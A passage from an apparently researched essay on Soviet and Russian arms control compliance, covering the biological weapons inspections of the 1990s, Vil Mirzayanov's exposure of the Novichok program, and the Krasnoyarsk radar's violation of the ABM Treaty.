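The basic accusation was already public. The US government first reported to Congress in January 1984 that the Soviet Union was violating the BWC, according to the State Department (2025). But after their protest of May 1990, the two governments did not publicly disclose Pasechnik's evidence or the scale of the program he described.

Their reasons are partly inferred. Kelly, who took part in all the visits that followed, writes that the turmoil of the last Soviet years limited how hard the West could press. In 1990 the two governments also wanted Gorbachev's cooperation on German unification and on START, a treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons. The US Senate would have to approve START, and a public charge that Moscow was cheating on an existing treaty would have given senators a good reason to reject a new one. The charge would also have hurt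 Gorbachev, whom both governments wanted to keep in power.

The quiet approach led Gorbachev to invite British and American experts to visit suspect sites, at first without asking for anything in return. Kelly thinks such an investigation would have been inconceivable earlier. If Bush had publicly called Gorbachev a liar, Moscow might have responded as it had over Sverdlovsk, when it flatly denied the accusation and kept the city closed. Keeping the matter private also gave Gorbachev a chance to shut the program down without a humiliating confession.

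Gorbachev didn't take it, despite more than a year of private appeals. He risked very little by lying privately to Bush or Thatcher. Meanwhile, the other members of the Biological Weapons Convention met in September 1991 to improve its data exchange. Most of them presumably didn't know what Pasechnik had said.

Washington handled the Krasnoyarsk radar differently. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* quotes the American warning to Moscow that there could be no START agreement until the Soviets corrected the radar violation. Shevardnadze admitted the violation in October 1989. Bush signed START in July 1991, while the biological weapons question was still unresolved.

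This comparison partly supports a tougher approach. Satellites could confirm that the Soviets had torn down a radar, but not that a laboratory had changed its research. Threatening START might have brought an earlier admission about germ weapons, though probably not proof that the work had stopped. Silence was a reasonable risk until the first visits in January 1991, but it is harder to defend after the inspectors came home with evidence that their hosts were lying.

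### Yeltsin's admission and decree

Leitenberg writes that after Yeltsin took over from Gorbachev, the United States forced him to admit publicly that the Soviet Union had run an offensive program and that it had continued until March 1992. The State Department dates his announcement to 11 April. Yeltsin ordered an end to the program and promised the American president and the British prime minister that he would dismiss the military officials who had run it.

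Yeltsin didn't dismiss these officials. According to Leitenberg, they had advised him in January to continue the program, and he apparently thought that a decree would be enough to end it. He therefore had to rely on them both to carry out the decree and to tell him whether they had. Kelly wrote in 2002 that many senior directors at Biopreparat who had been directly involved in the illegal work also still had their jobs.

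Kelly counts the admission among the successes of what became known as the trilateral process, the joint effort by Britain, the United States and Russia to settle the matter. The formal agreement came only in September 1992, so the credit must belong to the earlier visits and private pressure. He also thinks the process influenced Yeltsin's decision to give up Moscow's reserved right under the Geneva Protocol to retaliate with germ weapons if attacked with them.

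But Zilinskas writes that after Vladimir Putin became president, senior officials withdrew the admission and went back to claiming that the Soviet program had been purely defensive. Russia's 1992 declaration to the United Nations might have made that harder if it had been complete. Even an honest declaration would have left a lot out because, as Kelly points out, the form covered only research and development since 1946. He wanted a full account of past programs, which governments could exchange confidentially to avoid teaching anyone how to make the weapons.

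### What Russia agreed to in September 1992

More people from the program defected in 1992. On 22 August the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, and Lawrence Eagleburger of the US State Department protested again, citing new information about Pasechnik's old institute. Senior officials from the three countries met in Moscow on 10 and 11 September, and on 14 September their governments issued a joint statement, now usually called the Trilateral Statement.

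According to the text, Russia had stopped offensive research, dismantled its production lines, closed its test facilities and dissolved the defense ministry department in charge. The American and British governments were saying that same month that the program continued, so they evidently accepted the text without fully believing it, in return for a chance to check its claims.

Russia agreed to accept visits to any nonmilitary biological site at any time, as long as the visitors respected commercial secrets. It also promised to explain how it had dismantled the program and to provide a clearer version of its UN declaration. Leitenberg writes that Russia also committed to opening the defense ministry's sites. Kelly mentions only nonmilitary sites in his summary of the terms, but he says the talks soon centered on procedures for visiting military ones. Russia most likely accepted military visits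 in principle and left the terms for later.

The three governments planned six working groups on subjects including joint work on biological defense, help with converting factories to civilian use, and long-term exchanges of scientists. Kelly says that only the visits to nonmilitary sites took place, because the dispute over access to military sites kept the other plans from going ahead. The abandoned plans included several of those that would have helped Russia most.

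### What the inspectors could do

The first exercise was an inquiry that Yeltsin ordered into Pasechnik's old institute. A commission of senior Russian academics met there from 18 to 21 November 1992, with British and American observers. In practice, the observers asked the questions while the commission watched. The commission concluded that the institute was doing nothing improper. Kelly writes that the observers were "deeply frustrated" by the work still going on there and by the shallowness of the inquiry.

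The inspectors had to give only 24 hours' notice of a site visit and a written statement of their concerns, though they sometimes gave a weekend's notice because travel was difficult. In May 1993 the three governments agreed on further rules. The hosts had to brief the visitors and provide staff who were allowed to discuss past work, but they could limit recording and sampling. They could also use "managed access", which lets a host keep inspectors away from sensitive areas if it satisfies their concerns in some other way. Kelly concluded that managed access works only when the host is very cooperative, and that hosts who abuse it create new suspicions.

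The teams visited an animal virus institute at Pokrov and a chemical plant at Berdsk in October 1993. In January 1994 they visited another chemical plant, at Omutninsk, and returned to Obolensk. By then Alibek could confirm that the Soviet side had misled the visitors in January 1991, and Kelly found his information valuable.

The inspectors were entitled to visit only four sites, so the definition of a site mattered a great deal. Berdsk and Omutninsk both shared their grounds with other organizations that the inspectors wanted to see. The Russians defined a site by who legally owned it rather than by the fence around it, and would open a neighboring building only if the inspectors gave up a visit somewhere else.

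Even so, Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk all contained evidence of suspicious activity since 1975. The inspectors found large-scale production areas in reinforced buildings, chambers for testing airborne germs, and space for weapon-filling lines. Some laboratories had much stronger protection against leaks than their current work required. None of this was what Kelly calls a "smoking gun", but he judged that the visits confirmed Pasechnik's account of the sites they covered and produced evidence of Soviet violations from 1975 to 1991.

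### How the talks broke down

Moscow had asked for return visits as early as the first technical meetings in late 1990. A Soviet team toured four American sites in December 1991, and in February and March 1994 Russian teams visited three more in the United States and one in Britain. Kelly thought agreeing to the visits had been a mistake because they shifted attention away from Russia and gave Moscow chances to make counteraccusations, though he also thought the mistake was hard to avoid. Agreeing did at least keep the process going.

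At Vigo, Indiana, the Russians saw a plant that the United States had equipped during the Second World War to grow anthrax and fill bombs with it. The equipment was now dilapidated, and the site belonged to the drug company Pfizer, which also had to admit the Russians to its plant at Groton, Connecticut. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that Vice President Al Gore had to intervene. In Liverpool, the Russians suspected Evans Medical of making anthrax. The company had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops during the Gulf War, and it handled the visit comfortably.

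The visits to Pfizer alarmed the American drug industry, which nobody seems to have intended. Kelly names the industry's hostility as one reason the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the BWC in July 2001.

The talks were already failing by the spring of 1994. In London that April, the British and Americans gave a confidential account of their own past weapons programs, but the Russians offered nothing in return. The proposed rules for future visits would have limited each one to two days and kept inspectors out of parts of a site. The Russians finally gave a presentation on the Soviet program in Moscow in October, but it fell well short of what the other two governments expected. The senior diplomats met once more, in October 1995, and only added to the list of disputes.

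Leitenberg blames the Russian negotiators for running the talks "into the ground", and Yeltsin for ignoring repeated appeals from Bill Clinton. Kelly agrees that Russia refused to account for its program, but he spreads the blame more widely, citing "a lack of collective resolve". The last event he records supports this view. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to the US secretary of state, Warren Christopher, and received no reply, at a time when Washington had other business with Moscow that was more likely to succeed.

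### What could the treaty have done?

The BWC gave governments very little recourse once Russia stopped cooperating. Kelly expected Russia to veto any investigation by the UN Security Council. The UN Secretary-General could investigate an alleged biological weapons attack only if the accused state agreed, and could not investigate a suspicious laboratory.

Inspectors could do more in Iraq because they had more power. Several veterans of the Russian visits later worked for the UN commission that searched for Iraq's weapons in the 1990s. Iraq, like the Soviet Union, denied everything until an important defector talked. But Iraq had just lost a war and had no veto on the Security Council, which gave the inspectors far more intrusive powers. Kelly thought Russia was unlikely ever to accept similar powers.

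### The laboratories that aid opened, and three that stayed closed

Western funding achieved more than diplomacy at the civilian sites. Leitenberg writes that American and European programs to convert Biopreparat and agriculture ministry facilities gave outsiders access to the sites and assurance that the work there was legitimate. Some of the money went through the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. The institutes had lost much of their state funding, which gave them a strong reason to let foreigners in.

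Kelly was less impressed, saying that the aid built some confidence but rarely revealed much about the past or proved that Russia was complying now. Obolensk, for example, had turned to legitimate work more because of Russia's economic collapse than because of arms control. The dispute over Russia's compliance, which the aid was meant to ease, also threatened the aid. In April 2002 the US government declined to certify that Russia was complying with the BWC. According to Rissanen, an analyst who followed the treaty talks in Geneva, this hampered the program that paid for much of the work.

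Aid did not give outsiders access to the defense ministry's three main laboratories, at Kirov, Yekaterinburg (formerly Sverdlovsk) and Sergiyev Posad (formerly Zagorsk). These mattered more than the sites that did open, since Kelly describes Biopreparat as "at the periphery of the programme". The Bangor Daily News reported in 2012 that Leitenberg and Zilinskas assumed the military still kept the genetically engineered strains in its collections. That assumption is reasonable, but no outsider has been able to inspect the collections.

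### What Washington says about Russia now

The State Department's findings on Russian biological weapons have changed over the years. In 2005 the department named Russia among six countries that possessed or were pursuing such weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. Its 2012 report was milder, saying it was "unclear" whether Russia had met its obligations, which the Heritage Foundation criticized in *Annual Compliance Report*. By April 2021 the department had concluded that Russia maintains an offensive program, a finding quoted by NDU Press (2023).

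The State Department's April 2025 report went further, describing the Soviet program as "absorbed, not dismantled" and Russia as able to produce and deploy biological agents. The public text gives several grounds for suspicion. Russia keeps its military sites closed, has made it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet program, and reports year after year that it has "nothing new to declare" about its defensive research. The department also says that Russia has never revealed its military sites in these declarations. If so, Russia has been less open than the Soviet Union, which named four military laboratories in 1987. This is good evidence of secrecy but weaker evidence of a current weapons program, though the department may have better evidence in its classified files.

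The most visible change is at Sergiyev Posad, the town where Shevardnadze took Baker sightseeing in 1990. The State Department reports that expensive renovations continued there in 2024 at the 48th Central Scientific Research Institute, which once worked on turning viruses into weapons. NTI's *Risky Business* describes satellite images of a huge expansion, consistent with a laboratory for very dangerous germs. The site's commander has called the site the "backbone" of Russia's biological defenses. That may be true, since a defensive laboratory would need a similar building, but the expansion is hard to reconcile with having nothing new to declare.

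The two governments held no talks on the subject in 2024, and Washington imposed sanctions instead. In June 2026 Russia's defense ministry made its own accusation, saying that newly declassified American documents showed Ukraine had violated the BWC, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). The ministry pointed to a map of laboratories that had studied plague, anthrax and other diseases. Such studies are legal if their purpose is peaceful, so the map doesn't show a violation.

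In October 2026 the World Health Organization learned from the press that a 28-year-old employee of a plague research institute in Irkutsk, Siberia, had died after developing severe pneumonia. Russia denied that she had died of plague or that there had been a laboratory accident. *Russia says lab worker didn’t die of plague* (Young, 2026) reported that officials had initially monitored nearly 200 of her contacts. On 7 October, *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague* (Knox, 2026) reported that the department had made a formal request. Three days later the WHO still had no confirmed diagnosis. The institute routinely studies plague, and nothing made public about the case points to weapons work. But no international agreement requires Russia to disclose a laboratory escape if one did occur, according to Think Global Health's *Russia's Suspected Plague Incident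 and the Limits of Disease Reporting* (2026).

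## How did Vil Mirzayanov expose the Novichok program?

Vil Mirzayanov took what he knew about the Novichok program to newspapers in Moscow. Pasechnik and Alibek went to foreign intelligence officers instead, and the public did not hear from either man for years. Mirzayanov's first articles gave so little technical detail that Western experts doubted them. The Russian officials who prosecuted him provided the best early evidence that he was telling the truth.

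### A chemist who looked for leaks

Mirzayanov worked for 27 years at the State Union Scientific Research Institute for Organic Chemistry and Technology (GosNIIOKhT) in Moscow. Its chemists had worked out how to make sarin, soman and VX, the standard Soviet nerve agents. CISSM's *A History of Soviet and Russian Chemical Weapons* (2019) describes their next project, code-named Foliant, as a search for a "fourth generation" of chemical weapons, after the gases of the First World War and two generations of nerve agents.

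On 25 March 1983 the Soviet leadership secretly ordered the institute to develop binary versions of the new agents. A binary weapon carries two less harmful chemicals that combine into a nerve agent on the way to the target. According to Proekt's *The Secret Folio* (2018), an investigation by Russian journalists, the chemists made hundreds of compounds and considered four successful.

Mirzayanov ran the department that protected the institute against foreign technical intelligence; he did not design these agents. A Moscow newspaper described his role in November 1992, in an article translated in Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Arms Control* (1992), a US government collection of press reports. Mirzayanov called his department a purely technical service that monitored what the institute released into the air and analyzed its outflows. His staff had to find traces of the chemists' work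 before a foreign spy did, because a spy with a sample of the wastewater might have been able to work out what they were making.

To do that, he had to know what the institute was making and how it hid the work. He had less basis for judging how well the finished weapons performed.

### Three newspaper stories

Mirzayanov first went public on 10 October 1991, when the Moscow newspaper *Kuranty* published his article about the experimental production of a new poison. His wife said that nobody in the West reacted but that his superiors noticed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jailed Russian Chemist Is Free-Speech Hero* (1992). When the institute cut its staff the following February, he was one of the first to lose their jobs.

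He tried again with Lev Fyodorov, a chemist at the Russian Academy of Sciences who campaigned against pollution. Their article, "Poisoned Policy," appeared in the weekly *Moscow News* on 20 September 1992. They wrote that GosNIIOKhT had developed an agent more potent than VX, that a factory had made an industrial batch in the spring of 1991, and that field tests had taken place in the first three months of 1992. They also reported that Gorbachev had awarded the program's leaders the Lenin Prize. He gave the award in April 1991, ten months after he and Bush agreed to stop producing chemical weapons.

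The tests took place on a remote plateau in Uzbekistan. According to Mirzayanov and Fyodorov, the military avoided its better-known range at Shikhany, in the Saratov region, because hiding from American satellites there had become "too cumbersome".

Green Left's *Secret trial of Russian scientist* pointed out that the article did not name the agent or give its formula. Shortly before it came out, the two men visited Will Englund, the Moscow correspondent of the *Baltimore Sun*. In *What A Brave Russian Scientist Told Me About Novichok, The Nerve Agent*, Englund (2018) recalled that they hoped Western coverage would protect them, since Russia depended on American aid. The Western experts he consulted were skeptical, "to put it mildly".

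Englund spent the next month finding other scientists from the institute. On 18 October he published a longer story that revealed the names Foliant and Novichok ("newcomer"). Lowry (2018) reproduces the story in *Novichuk*.

Proekt credits Mirzayanov with giving the newspaper the name Novichok. He denied telling its reporter anything about Foliant, but he was facing trial and had good reason to say so. Englund remembers finding more sources, which supports the denial, and the story cites "scientists" at the laboratory, in the plural. So several insiders were probably talking by October 1992.

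### The arrest and the secret law

The order for Mirzayanov's arrest is dated 20 October, two days after Englund's second story. Officers of the Security Ministry, which had taken over the KGB's domestic work, arrived at his apartment early on 22 October. Fyodorov said Mirzayanov kept them out for an hour while he telephoned people he knew. The officers also detained Fyodorov but released him after questioning. Fyodorov had never signed a secrecy pledge at the academy, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Trial of Scientist Raises Doubts About Russian Freedoms*.

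A court released Mirzayanov on 3 November, on condition that he not leave town. He maintained that he had never promised to keep the research secret. But his wife told the Los Angeles Times that he had signed an oath of silence when he joined the institute.

A bigger problem for the prosecutors was that Russia had no law defining a state secret. They relied on a secret list carried over from Soviet times. In March 1993, five months after the arrest, Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin retroactively added chemical weapons to it. The American writer David Wise described this in a newspaper article that Moynihan (1994) read into the US Senate record in *Russia's Secret Nerve Gas*. Waller, an American who wanted Washington to defend the scientists, writes in *Post-Soviet Sakharovs* that Chernomyrdin's decree was also secret.

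Mirzayanov's trial opened behind closed doors on 6 January 1994, six days before Bill Clinton was due in Moscow for a summit. The court adjourned after half an hour because a judge and the defense lawyer were ill. Mirzayanov then refused to take part, arguing that the constitution barred prosecutions under secret laws, and went back to jail. The American ambassador, Thomas Pickering, said it seemed strange to prosecute someone "for telling the truth".

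On 11 March the chief prosecutor dropped all charges. A week earlier the foreign minister had said Yeltsin was eager to see the case end, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Arms Whistle-Blower Cleared* (1994). Wise gave much of the credit to Western pressure.

Englund adds that his own interpreter supplied the excuse. Security officers questioned Englund in 1993, and he refused to sign their version of his answers. The interpreter signed it instead and later declared it inaccurate. Englund's memory is imperfect, since he misdates Mirzayanov's arrest to 1993, but he agrees with Wise that the government was under foreign pressure to find a way out.

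### How the prosecutors confirmed the story

Leonid Syukasev, the prosecutor supervising the investigators, told the newspaper *Izvestiya* that the "facts" Mirzayanov had published were indisputably on the list of state secrets. This suggested that Mirzayanov had not invented the program, since officials could have said so if he had.

The chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Kolesnikov, was more explicit in a letter to the investigators on 29 April 1993, which Proekt obtained. He complained of the "unilateral disclosure of the results of our chemical weapons research and development" and objected that Mirzayanov had given details that Russia would not provide to other countries in its future declarations. Russia had signed the CWC three months earlier. Kolesnikov may have meant only that the treaty didn't require such detail, but the letter suggests that the military did not plan to volunteer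 much about the new agents.

In December 1993, Joshua Lederberg, the president of the New York Academy of Sciences, wrote that unless the Russians dropped the case, "we must conclude that Mirzayanov was telling the truth". His reasoning is sound about the program's existence. But a government can prosecute someone for an article that mixes real secrets with mistakes, so the case could not show that everything in the article was correct.

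In public, Russian officials mostly argued that the work was legal. Anatoly Kuntsevich, a general who had helped lead the weapons program and now headed Yeltsin's committee on chemical disarmament, correctly said that no agreement in force banned research or testing. He also said that Russia was honoring its promise not to produce chemical weapons, but this is hard to reconcile with an industrial batch made in 1991, four years after Gorbachev announced an end to production.

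### The chemists who backed him up

Andrei Zheleznyakov, who had tested the agents at GosNIIOKhT, was injured by one in 1987. According to Waller, a test chamber leaked while managers were rushing to finish tests in time to compete for the Lenin Prize. The KGB told Zheleznyakov's doctors that he had eaten a bad sausage, much as Soviet officials had blamed meat for the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk. He received a disability pension as long as he kept quiet. In late 1992, seriously ill with liver disease and epilepsy, he spoke out in support of Mirzayanov and Fyodorov. He died in July 1993.

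Vladimir Uglev was an even more useful witness, because he had made some of the agents himself at the institute's branch in Shikhany. As a local councilor, he had immunity from prosecution. In early 1993 he described in a magazine how he and his colleagues had spent fifteen years developing hundreds of compounds. He lost his job, and the Security Ministry opened an investigation.

All three chemists worked for the same institute, so some of what they said may have been shared gossip. But Zheleznyakov was injured in the accident and Uglev knew the chemistry from his own lab work, so neither depended on Mirzayanov for his main point.

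Uglev also contradicted Mirzayanov by telling Proekt that nobody had succeeded in making a binary version of the agent he considered the best of the four. He said the generals "simply deceived" the Soviet leadership to win their Lenin Prize, and that Kuntsevich admitted this to him in 1995. Mirzayanov's own later book describes a disappointing test of a binary bomb. Uglev estimated that the program made 200 kilograms of agent, while Mirzayanov estimated up to 10 tons.

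Uglev is probably the better source on the binary weapons, because he worked on the chemistry and Mirzayanov did not. The 1992 articles therefore seem to have been right that the Soviet Union had developed a new family of nerve agents, but less reliable on whether it had turned them into working binary weapons.

### Why Western governments said so little

The Western experts' doubts were reasonable in September 1992, when their only evidence was a newspaper report of an unnamed poison. Those doubts became harder to justify when a second insider gave Germany a sample. According to the German broadcaster DW, a Russian scientist who was a secret informant in the early 1990s offered material on the new weapons in return for asylum. Some German officials feared that accepting it would make Germany look interested in building such weapons. Chancellor Helmut Kohl eventually allowed a Swedish laboratory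 to analyze the sample, and the Swedes passed the formula to German intelligence and the defense ministry.

Kohl had the findings shared with Germany's closest allies, including the American and British intelligence services. Some NATO countries then made small amounts to test antidotes and protective gear. They kept this from the public to avoid damaging relations with Yeltsin, according to a news agency report carried by NDTV (2018). The governments that kept quiet included those that had stayed silent about Pasechnik in 1990 to protect Gorbachev.

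The American government also wanted the Senate to approve the CWC. Waller (1997), in *The chemical weapons coverup*, accused the Clinton administration of hiding awkward facts to win the vote. *The Washington Times* had just made public a classified Pentagon report on Foliant, and Waller claimed that the administration asked Russia to stop only because this embarrassed it. Waller opposed the treaty, so he had a reason to make the administration look bad. He acknowledged that Pickering had defended Mirzayanov in Moscow, but wrote that officials in Washington had kept silent. His complaint about secrecy is fair, since most of the leaked information had appeared in newspapers years before.

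In 2002, the Bush administration declined to certify Russia's compliance, partly because of concerns about biological weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), it also still wanted more information about Russia's earlier development of new chemical agents.

### Why the agents stayed off the treaty's list

The CWC bans any toxic chemical that a state makes for use as a weapon, whether or not the treaty names it. Some Russian journalists wrongly claimed in 1994 that Russia could legally keep Novichok because it was not named in the treaty, and Waller made a similar mistaken argument in 1997.

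The list still matters for enforcement. An annex to the treaty sorts particular chemicals into schedules, and members must declare their work with Schedule 1 chemicals and accept strict checks on it. While the new agents were missing from the schedules, Russia did not have to report them routinely, and inspectors had much less reason to look for them.

Mirzayanov came to see the list as the treaty's main advantage. In 1993 and 1994 he had advised against ratifying the treaty. In a 1997 letter to Senator Richard Lugar, published by the Federation of American Scientists, he wrote that he had not understood at first that members could add new chemicals to the list. He now thought the treaty was the best way to bring the Novichok program under control.

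But for more than twenty years, no member got the agents added. Russia had an obvious reason not to propose it. To propose it themselves, Western governments would have had to identify the compounds publicly and, in effect, accuse Moscow of hiding them. They probably judged that better inspections were not worth a quarrel with Russia and the risk of helping other countries make the agents.

That calculation changed after 4 March 2018, when someone used a Novichok agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Both survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman who came into contact with the poison that June, died. Britain blamed Russia. Russia's ambassador to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty, denied that Moscow had ever worked on such agents,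 but Kolesnikov's 1993 letter makes that very hard to believe.

Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding the agents to Schedule 1, and Russia made a rival proposal. In April 2019 Russia objected to the Western proposal and Burundi to the Russian one, according to CBW Events (2019). Russia later revised its proposal, and the treaty's members accepted both proposals by consensus on 27 November, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019). Kimball's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* describes this as the first change to the annex in the treaty's history.

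The additions took effect on 7 June 2020, almost 29 years after Mirzayanov's article in *Kuranty*. That August, the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny was poisoned with Novichok. Moscow denied responsibility. In October, journalists from several countries reported that scientists from the original program were still working on such agents at civilian institutes, according to *Three Questions to John Hart*. Listing the agents gave inspectors more power over any laboratory Russia declared, but could not force Russia to declare one.

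### Should he have published the formulas?

Mirzayanov was cautious at first. His 1992 article had no formulas, and *Chemical Weapons Disarmament in Russia* (Smithson, Mirzayanov and Lajoie, 1995) mentioned Novichok only by name. But in 2008, when he was living in the United States, he published *State Secrets*, a memoir that contained six formulas, according to the Russian state news agency TASS.

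In 1993, Uglev had set out the best arguments for and against publishing the formulas. He told Waller that if specialists knew them, they would finally take the chemists' warnings seriously. A treaty also can't list a compound its members can't identify. But Uglev feared that corrupt officers would sell the agents abroad, and pointed out that a buyer would need only the formula. He wanted Russia to announce the new agents officially and put them under international control, and said he and his colleagues would not tolerate an "uncontrolled release" of the information. Publishing the formulas in a book anyone could buy was much closer to an uncontrolled release than to the official announcement he wanted.

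American officials tried to stop people discussing the book. In April 2009 the State Department told its delegates to a meeting of the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate controls on chemical exports, to "express a lack of familiarity with the issue" if anyone mentioned the book and to suggest leaving it to experts at home. *Various Secrecy Issues* (2011), from the blog Moon of Alabama, quotes the leaked instructions, which give no reason. A likely reason is that a serious discussion would have shown other countries that the formulas were accurate. TASS says that the OPCW also noticed the book and took no action.

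Secrecy also had dangers. In 1995 a Russian banker, Ivan Kivelidi, died from a poison. Prosecutors said Leonid Rink, the head of a laboratory at Shikhany, had made it, and both Mirzayanov and Uglev later thought it was a Novichok agent. According to case papers obtained by Proekt, security officers had concluded they could not charge Rink for making such a substance because it was too new to be on Russia's list of dangerous poisons. Kivelidi died more than a decade before *State Secrets* was published, and the source of the poison was someone who already had access.

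Publishing the formulas in the book seems to have achieved little in the ten years after 2008. The American and British governments had known about the German sample since the 1990s, so they did not need Mirzayanov to tell them what to add to the treaty. He could have sent the formulas to the OPCW confidentially, but the allies had been silent for so long that he had little reason to expect a response. When governments finally acted in 2019, they had to identify the new families of agents themselves in a public treaty annex.

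## Was the Krasnoyarsk radar exposed by an insider?

An American satellite, not an insider, exposed the radar in July 1983, and the discovery was public within weeks. Shevardnadze was an insider because he belonged to the leadership responsible for the radar, but when he admitted six years later that it broke the ABM Treaty, he was confirming an accusation that Washington had been making for years. Less than ten months after this admission, he told Baker that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons. Comparing the two statements helps to explain when a government will confess.

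### The wrong place and the wrong direction

Article VI(b) of the ABM Treaty allowed each side to build new early-warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A radar on the coast that faces the sea can detect approaching missiles but is badly placed to help shoot them down over the interior, whereas one deep inland can track falling warheads and pass their positions to interceptors.

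The rule was also meant to provide a warning. Such radars take years to build, so a government that saw one going up in a forbidden place would know well in advance that the other side might be preparing a nationwide defense. In his *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, sent to Reagan in July 1988, Colin Powell reported that American officials all considered the rule essential to the treaty for this reason.

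The Krasnoyarsk radar broke both parts of the rule. It stood near the town of Abalakovo, about 760 kilometers from the nearest border, and faced northeast across some 4,000 kilometers of Soviet territory.

*History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) traces the Krasnoyarsk radar to a plan the Soviet government approved in September 1979. The plan called for a series of large Daryal radars, and this one was to close a gap in coverage to the northeast. A legal site would have been on the remote northeastern coast. An American official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* thought building there would have cost somewhat more. The planners probably chose the inland site to save money and trouble.

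### A satellite on a routine sweep

By the time American analysts identified the radar, workers had stacked antenna modules about three-quarters of the way up the transmitter building. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a secret report by the office that studied satellite pictures, estimated from progress at similar sites that construction had begun two to two and a half years earlier. The receiver building, 840 meters away, was to be 86 meters high.

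Satellites had therefore missed a very large building site for at least two years. The Los Angeles Times blamed cloud and the long Arctic night. The site is well south of the Arctic Circle, so cloud is the better explanation, although the Americans may also not have been looking there. *Soviet SALT Cheating*, published by the Heritage Foundation on 5 August 1983, says the photographs came from a "routine sweep" of the eastern Soviet Union. If that is right, no spy or émigré had told the Americans where to look.

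People outside government could later check the charge. In April 1987, *Jane's Defence Weekly* published a picture of the radar from a Swedish commercial company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987).

### Could it have been for tracking satellites?

Moscow replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space. This was a clever defense because a statement attached to the treaty allowed large radars anywhere for that purpose. Here too, legality depended on purpose, but a radar's purpose is much easier to tell from its design than a fermenter's is.

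The Krasnoyarsk radar's antennas tilted back 20 degrees, like those of the other new Soviet early-warning radars that the National Photographic Interpretation Center had measured. On older early-warning radars, that angle gave a view from the horizon to about 65 degrees above it, which suits detecting missiles as they appear. Soviet radars intended mainly for tracking satellites combined antennas tilted at 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees to cover the whole sky. The Krasnoyarsk radar also pointed directly at the gap in the early-warning network.

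The Soviet claim was partly true. Podvig writes that the radar would certainly have tracked objects in space as well, since Soviet planners also used their early-warning radars for that. But if tracking space objects were enough to qualify for the exemption, the Soviet Union could have put any of its early-warning radars wherever it liked. Podvig concludes that the radar should have counted as an early-warning radar because it was the same type as the early-warning radars at Pechora and Gabala.

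American officials disagreed about whether the radar had the more alarming purpose of "battle management", or directing interceptors during an attack. The Pentagon stressed that it could become part of a nationwide defense. Twenty senators later argued that the inland site reduced Moscow's warning time by at least six minutes, a strange choice for an early-warning radar.

The CIA was more doubtful. *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (Gordon, 1986) reported that the agency's deputy director for intelligence, Robert Gates, told Congress that such radars were "potentially quite vulnerable" to attack and that analysts differed over how well this one would suit missile defense. The photo analysts had also noted that the battle-management radars near Moscow leaned back 25 degrees rather than 20.

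Podvig's history supports the CIA's doubters, since the 1979 plan was for an early-warning network. He adds that the only American missiles that could exploit the northeastern gap were on submarines in the Pacific and were unsuited to a disarming first strike. Losing six minutes of warning there would not have mattered much. But the radar was illegal whether it was for early warning or battle management, so the Americans could prove the violation without settling why Moscow had committed it.

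### Three congressmen in an empty building

In September 1987 the Soviet government let three Democratic members of Congress, Thomas Downey, Bob Carr and Jim Moody, visit the site with four staff members and two scientists. They were the first Westerners to see it from the ground. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987), they spent about four hours in the two main buildings, took about 1,000 photographs and more than two hours of video, and collected some concrete samples.

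The visitors found the construction shoddy and at least two years from completion. The walls had no reinforcement against a nuclear blast, which a radar meant to direct a battle would presumably need. They concluded that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time".

The first part of this was useful, but the legal conclusion was weak. According to *The Signal from Krasnoyarsk*, by Zimmerman, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, the visitors reasoned that the radar wasn't yet "deployed" because it wasn't working. Zimmerman replied that the treaty explicitly covers facilities under construction. He was only partly right, because that clause is about components of missile defense systems, and the treaty deals with early-warning radars in a separate article. His better argument was that the US government defined "deploy" as putting something in a particular place, which the Soviets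 had certainly done. The visitors' reading would also have made the rule useless as a warning, since there would have been no violation until the radar was ready.

The visitors also couldn't tell whether the Soviets were building the radar slowly or already taking it apart. Zimmerman wrote that they saw no equipment for sending or receiving signals, "not even antennas", although American analysts had watched workers install antenna modules in 1983. Some of the fittings looked used, and someone seemed to have cut the cables.

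The State Department said the visit changed nothing. According to its *Memorandum of Conversation*, Secretary of State George Shultz told Shevardnadze a year later that the visit had only confirmed what the Americans already knew. Shultz was right that the radar violated the ABM Treaty.

### What Katayev wrote in December 1986

Katayev, the Central Committee staff member, had reached the same conclusion as the Americans nine months before the congressmen arrived. In a note dated 24 December 1986, he wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b) because its antenna faced the country's interior. He added that Moscow had given the Americans "numerous explanations" about monitoring space, which they disputed. The National Security Archive has published translated extracts from the note.

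Soviet officials kept giving the explanation anyway. In March 1987 an American senator complained that they were still rejecting the charge publicly and through private diplomatic channels, according to the Congressional Record's *Introduction of Bills and Joint Resolutions* (1987). That September they told the visiting congressmen that the radar was simply for tracking satellites.

The note proves that someone close to the top of the Soviet system knew about the violation by the end of 1986. It doesn't show that Gorbachev or Shevardnadze read it. Katayev was also an insider who kept quiet. Leaking the note would have embarrassed the Soviet government, but it would have told the Americans little about the radar that they hadn't already worked out.

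### What the denials cost Moscow

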